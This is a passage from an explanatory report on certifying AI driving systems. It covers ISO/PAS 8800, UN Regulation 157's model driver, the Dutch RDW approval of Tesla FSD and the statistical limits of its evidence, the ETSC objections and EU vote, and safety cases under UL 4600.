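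None of these documents is a law, and IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use. These documents become binding when a customer's contract or a regulation requires them, so a carmaker can require its suppliers to follow ISO/PAS 8800 even if no authority does.

### From following a process to showing a failure rate

Yang and Wang call their monitoring method a "practical, certifiable pathway" under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. It turns safety goals into precise rules and keeps records for auditors, which both standards call for. Their monitor caught 29 of 31 failures of a simulated pedestrian detector.

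However, the test results leave a lot of uncertainty. With 95 per cent confidence, the monitor could miss up to about 21 per cent of such failures. Yang and Wang calculate that false alarms could occur in up to 3.6 per cent of ordinary scenarios, or up to about two an hour if each scenario lasts a minute. An auditor can confirm that the developers followed the process, but ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't determine whether these figures are good enough.

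Conventional software doesn't need a measured failure rate either, as defenders of the process can fairly point out. But a pedestrian detector will certainly make some errors, so its safety depends on how many. The methods for conventional software also have decades of use behind them. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a method with no record of successful projects only an even chance of succeeding on the next one.

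The documents are most convincing for class I software and for AI that cannot affect the safety function. For a class II network at level A1, they help developers organise the evidence, but developers still have to link that evidence to a failure rate themselves.

Werling and colleagues show one way to make that link. Three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. To allow for the small sample, the calculation adds one miss to each count and divides by 1,002, which gives miss probabilities of p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake with a probability of

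p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the whole car directly would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters. The smaller test is enough only if the sensors' errors are independent. If two sensors fail together in one encounter in 10,000, the true probability of failure is about ten times the estimate, yet a test of 1,000 encounters would include no such case nine times out of ten. Werling and colleagues therefore separately analyze how the sensors' errors depend on each other.

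## What vehicle authorities accept as proof of safety

The standards don't specify an acceptable error rate for a learned controller, but a vehicle authority has to decide whether a car may go on sale. In Europe, an authority decides this in advance by granting a type approval, which covers every car built to the same design. Manufacturers can now seek that approval with fixed tests, a comparison with existing cars, or a safety case.

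The United States does not require an authority to approve vehicles before release, as RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, points out. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

### Fixed tests in a narrow domain

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself in its lane while the driver looks away. The original version took effect in 2021 and allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. The driver must take over when asked, and if they don't respond within about ten seconds, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition.

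Because the regulation covers so few situations, it can state many requirements as numbers. At 60 km/h, for example, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. Wagner, a researcher at the German Aerospace Centre, considers the requirements detailed enough to start programming them into a traffic simulator.

Where it gives no number, the regulation requires the car to limit the danger at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. An annex defines this driver for the case in which another car cuts in:

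| Step | Value in the model |
|---|---|
| The driver can notice the cut-in | When the other car is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| The driver recognises the risk | 0.4 s later |
| The driver starts to brake | After another 0.75 s |
| Braking reaches full strength | After another 0.6 s |
| Strongest braking | 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s² |

The automated car must avoid any crash that this driver could have avoided. It only has to make other crashes less severe.

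Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car moves in front of it at a steady 30 km/h. The gap closes at 8.33 m/s. The model driver needs the following distance:

- 9.6 metres pass in the 1.15 seconds before braking starts.
- 4.5 metres pass while the braking builds up, which lowers the closing speed to 6.1 m/s.
- 2.4 metres pass at full braking, because 6.1²/(2 × 7.6) ≈ 2.4.

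The total is 16.5 metres, measured from the moment the driver can notice the cut-in. Smaller gaps lead to a collision:

| Gap when the cut-in becomes noticeable | Result for the model driver |
|---|---|
| 20 m | No collision, 3.5 m to spare |
| 16.5 m | Collision only just avoided |
| 15 m | Collision at a speed difference of 17 km/h |
| 10 m | Collision at 30 km/h, almost without braking |

In *UN R157* (2022), the UN's vehicle forum WP.29 raised the top speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. If a car cuts in at 60 km/h, the model driver travelling at 130 km/h needs 53 metres.

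Whether the model driver is careful is debatable. It either does nothing or brakes fully, whereas a defensive driver would ease off when a car drifts towards the lane. The regulation now contains a second model that reacts more gradually. Researchers tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a car had cut in. One of them generally braked later than the human drivers had, and so crashed in situations where they had avoided a collision.

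Two of the seven assumptions nearly hold under Regulation 157, because in a motorway traffic jam engineers can specify most of the required behaviour and list most of the hazards. The regulation does not require a demonstrated failure rate. By the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound, one passed test rules out only failure probabilities above 95 per cent, and 100 passes rule out only those above about 3 per cent. If a programmed controller that receives exact distances passes at 17 metres, that is good evidence it would pass at 18, but a network that has to find the other vehicle in a camera image may pass with a car and still fail with an unusually shaped trailer. The regulation relies instead on the model driver as a yardstick and on an audit of the manufacturer's safety work, which is covered in a separate annex.

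### What became of Drive Pilot

Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in December 2021, the first approval for a system of this kind. Drive Pilot went on sale in May 2022 in the S-Class and the electric EQS. Drivers could use it on German motorways in dense traffic, in daylight and good weather. A later version worked at up to 95 km/h.

In January 2026, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class because demand was modest and development costs were high. Mercedes turned instead to an assistance system that works on many more roads but requires the driver to keep watching. Drive Pilot's narrow domain had made it easier to approve but also meant customers could seldom use it.

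### Comparison with existing cars

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates in cities as well as on motorways. Despite its name, it is an assistance system and falls under UN Regulation 171, which makes the driver responsible for watching the road and the system at all times.

FSD is an end-to-end learned controller and does not fit that regulation completely. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a presentation by two officials of the approval authority RDW, gives two reasons why such controllers may not comply. Fixed limits cannot always contain their behaviour in practice, and traditional tests rely on a repeatability that these controllers may lack. These are the specification and verification problems described earlier.

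Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law provides an exemption for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer has to explain the conflict and present test results that prove "at least an equivalent level of safety" to the rules it cannot meet. Until the EU decides, the approval applies only in the country that granted it and in those that choose to recognise it. RDW approved FSD under Article 39 on 10 April 2026, after an 18-month review.

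RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gives the main figures:

| Evidence | Amount |
|---|---|
| RDW's own test runs | More than 1,000 |
| Testing on tracks and public roads | More than 3,000 hours |
| Data from test cars using FSD in Europe | 1.8 million km |
| Driving by customers in the Netherlands from April to mid-June | About 24 million km in nearly 40,000 cars, without "relevant incidents" |

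RDW compared the European test cars with recent Teslas that did not have FSD. This is a better comparison than one with all cars on the road, many of which are old and lack automatic emergency braking. But 1.8 million km is a short distance for measuring harm. At the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about one reported injury over that distance. The comparison therefore probably relied on more frequent events, such as hard braking or leaving the lane, and how useful it is depends on how well those events predict injuries.

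The roads have to match as well. Suppose cars crash once per 10 million km on motorways and five times per 10 million km in towns, with or without FSD. If the FSD cars do 80 per cent of their driving on motorways and the others 40 per cent, the averages are

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4.

The FSD cars would seem 47 per cent safer even though the system made no difference. RDW says its data experts independently reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis, which should reveal such an error. It also says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Outsiders therefore have to trust the result.

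The Article 39 route does without the complete specification that Regulation 171 tried to supply. It relies instead on a comparison and, as RDW's reasoning shows, on the driver.

### What 24 million kilometres can show

Driving 24 million km without an incident shows with 95 per cent confidence, by the zero-failure bound, that incidents occur less than once per 8 million km, though the true rate could be just below that limit.

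Dutch roads have about one death per 200 million km driven, based on roughly 700 deaths and 140 billion motor-vehicle km a year. If any death would have counted as a relevant incident, the record rules out only death rates more than 25 times that average. Ordinary cars would have caused an average of 0.12 deaths over 24 million km, so even a system ten times as deadly would have had a 30 per cent chance of a clean record.

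Showing that FSD causes no more deaths than average would take about 600 million km of driving without a death. At the pace of those first months, the Dutch fleet would need four to five years to drive that far, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

RDW's explanation doesn't define "relevant", so it is unclear what the record shows about injuries. At the US rate, human drivers would have caused about 11 reported injuries over 24 million km. If RDW counts every injury as relevant, a record of none is strong evidence that the cars are safer than average, but if it counts only events serious enough to make it act, the record may be little evidence about injuries. RDW's later wording suggests the second meaning. In November it stated that it had not had to intervene over any relevant incident since April (San Vicente, *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »*, 2026). NodoZone's *La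 RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean the system made no mistakes, and that RDW gave no new distance or count of how often drivers took over.

### The driver as the safety channel

The incident record measures the car and driver together. If drivers correct 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, one incident per 8 million km could mean one dangerous error per 80,000 km. Only the number of takeovers could show how good the controller is by itself.

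In terms of the Simplex architecture, the network is the complex controller, and the driver decides when to switch and acts as the backup. The assumption that a safe state exists without the controller still holds, because the driver can brake and steer even if the network fails completely. But nobody has verified the driver as a backup, and the driver has to react quickly. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond travels 42 metres before responding.

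RDW relies on monitoring to keep drivers attentive. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether the driver's hands are free to take the wheel, though the driver doesn't have to hold it. Inattentive drivers receive warnings. If these don't help, the system eventually becomes temporarily unavailable.

RDW gave this monitoring as the reason why FSD was safer than other assistance systems in April, and again as the reason for calling FSD "at least as safe" in June. RDW did not claim in either statement that the network drives better than a person, and both statements depend on drivers staying attentive for months.

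Attention tends to fall as a system improves. Suppose an update reduces dangerous errors from one per 1,000 km to one per 10,000 km, but drivers then miss 10 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent. The rate of uncorrected errors is the same in both cases:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 per 100,000 km.

The car would be no safer even though the network was ten times better. Nobody has published figures showing whether this has happened with FSD in Europe, but the Tempe crash showed how inattentive even a paid test operator can become.

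### Objections and replies

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, has been the most persistent critic. In a letter to transport ministers, ETSC (2026) urged other countries not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than the manufacturer had publicly answered its questions.

ETSC asks for evidence that FSD improves safety beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. RDW replies that it tested the system itself and verified how Tesla collected its data. This answers the charge that RDW relied on Tesla's word, but it does not meet ETSC's request for public evidence.

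The dispute grew in June, when Reuters reported that Tesla had given regulators misleading statistics. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the figures misleading marketing. Tesla's claims included that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. The Dutch infrastructure minister told parliament that the figures were open to question but had played no part in the approval. RDW denied that Tesla had misled it (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). If the approval rests on RDW's own tests and the European data, the disputed figures don't undermine it.

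ETSC also points to two US investigations of FSD, one into cars running red lights and the other into missing warnings when camera visibility is poor. RDW said in April that the US and European versions are not comparable. That is a fair reason not to assume the same faults in Europe, but it also means that Tesla's much longer US record cannot count in favour of the European version. ETSC adds that Dutch drivers have filmed FSD crossing solid lane lines, so some errors have occurred on Dutch roads.

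ETSC cites the NTSB, which in March 2026 linked two fatal crashes to drivers' overreliance on such systems. In its letter, ETSC accepts that monitoring can reduce overreliance but finds no evidence that it eliminates the problem. RDW has no long-term European data to counter this, but it has required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, which should reveal a decline in driver attention sooner.

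The letter's last question is who would investigate a serious crash, since Europe has no counterpart to the NTSB or NHTSA. RDW monitors the cars and can impose measures on Tesla, but after a crash it would be examining the consequences of its own decision. This objection seems the hardest to answer because more testing wouldn't remove it.

RDW's independence also came into question in October. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. Such pressure is a reason to let others examine the evidence, although it doesn't prove that RDW gave way.

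### The speed margin and the EU vote

Drivers could originally set FSD to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. In September, ETSC called on the EU and its members to reject this function and a related one (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). Sweden, France and Germany had also raised concerns about speed.

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026, at Tesla's request, RDW approved a cut in the margin by which FSD can exceed the speed limit, from 50 to 10 per cent. In a 50 km/h zone, the highest setting is now 55 km/h instead of 75, which shortens the braking distance from 31 to 17 metres at a braking rate of 7 m/s². The margin returns to zero whenever the car starts. Two weeks later, according to *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026), RDW approved further restrictions,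 including a requirement that drivers hold the wheel when travelling above 130 km/h. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that RDW found no adverse effect on how the car drives and left the approval document unchanged. The finding is plausible for a speed cap, which is far easier to check than a change to the network's weights. Gouweleeuw and Mostert list assessing software updates among the tasks that continue after approval.

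Eleven other EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval by the start of December. EU-wide approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 members, together representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Traficom, the Finnish transport authority, had expected the vote in October. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports a further delay to 15 December.

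The outcome depends heavily on France and Germany, which together have about a third of the EU's population. Germany had made its support conditional on a new name and the 10 per cent margin, and Tesla has accepted both. France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France also asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. But Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, cites a letter in which the European Commission says all the parties involved still consider further technical changes necessary before approval.

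If the vote fails, the national approvals expire after six months. If it succeeds, the effects reach beyond Tesla because the Commission would then have to propose changes to Regulation 171 itself, as ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains. ETSC objects that a committee would in effect be making this policy in private, with no formal way for outsiders to contribute.

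### A safety case for cars without a driver

A comparison that relies on a supervising driver is of little use for a car without one. Since 2022, the EU has had approval rules for some fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a predefined area and cars that park themselves. On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted worldwide rules for automated driving as both a UN regulation and a global technical regulation. The UN regulation is for countries that approve vehicles in advance and recognise each other's approvals. The global technical regulation lets countries with other systems, including the United States, bring the same requirements into their national law.

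These rules don't prescribe a distance for every manoeuvre as Regulation 157 does. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, and the authority examines it along with three other things:

- Safety management. Auditors check how the company finds hazards, controls changes and learns from incidents.
- Test environments. The company has to show that its simulators and test tracks are credible, for instance by staging some simulated situations on a track and comparing the results.
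- Reporting in service. The company has to monitor its vehicles after release and report safety problems to the authority.

Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe similar checks in the Dutch approval process, so the Dutch authority already has some practice with them from the Tesla review.

A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, holds only for a stated use, so one for dry motorways proves nothing about snow. The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For a robotaxi that must not pass a stopped school bus, part of it might look like this:

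| Claim | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a stopped school bus | Staged and recorded encounters | A missed bus, for example in low sun |
| It waits until the bus's signals are off | Simulation and track tests | A car that stops and then drives on |
| Remote assistants don't send it past the bus | Training and records of their answers | A wrong answer, as in Austin in January 2026 |
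| Updates preserve all of this | Repeated tests for each release | A fault like that in Waymo's August 2025 release |

Laying out the argument makes omissions easier to find. If the third row were missing, a reviewer could ask what happens when the car requests help. But the main claim depends on all four rows, and in the worst case the doubts about each row add up, as they do over successive software releases.

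The idea came to driverless cars mainly through UL 4600, published in 2020 with Koopman as principal author. It was the first standard to base the whole assessment of an autonomous vehicle on a safety case. It contains long lists of topics, from unusual road users to maintenance mistakes, and the developer has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It sets no pass mark for performance and requires no particular technology. Developers must also define indicators that show when a claim no longer holds, which in the school bus example could be a single illegal pass.

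This approach drops more of the seven assumptions than the others. Manufacturers don't need a complete specification or a final list of hazards, as long as they can argue that their methods will find and correct what is missing. The design may change if the manufacturer controls the changes and keeps the argument up to date. The authority relies on the quality of the argument and the organisation behind it. The demonstrated failure rate becomes a claim that the manufacturer has to support, and the manufacturer also largely has to justify the target.

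### Arguments that favour their author's conclusion

A manufacturer writes a safety case to obtain an approval. Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the 27-version experiment, argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe will find reasons to believe that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

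The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the recent one for a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case started from the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. It left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and wrongly assessed the one that probably destroyed the aircraft.

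Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent assessor should review the argument, as UL 4600 requires. The assessor can look for evidence against each claim and reject the case if it has gaps. An explicit argument helps the assessor, who can challenge a written claim more easily than an unstated assumption.

The reply is sound in principle, but the Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed in that role. Besides belonging to a separate company, assessors therefore need access to the raw data, enough time, and freedom to say no without losing their next contract. A vehicle authority is more likely to have that freedom than a private adviser, though the emails about RDW's review suggest that it may still face pressure over scope and cost.

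In-service reporting provides a check independent of the safety case, because crashes happen whether or not the safety case predicted them, but it still depends on the company's honesty. After its car dragged a woman in San Francisco, Cruise sent NHTSA reports that left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted to submitting a false report. NHTSA could establish what had happened because there was video of the crash. An authority that receives only a monthly summary would find such an omission much harder to notice, so its right to inspect the underlying recordings matters as much as the duty to report.
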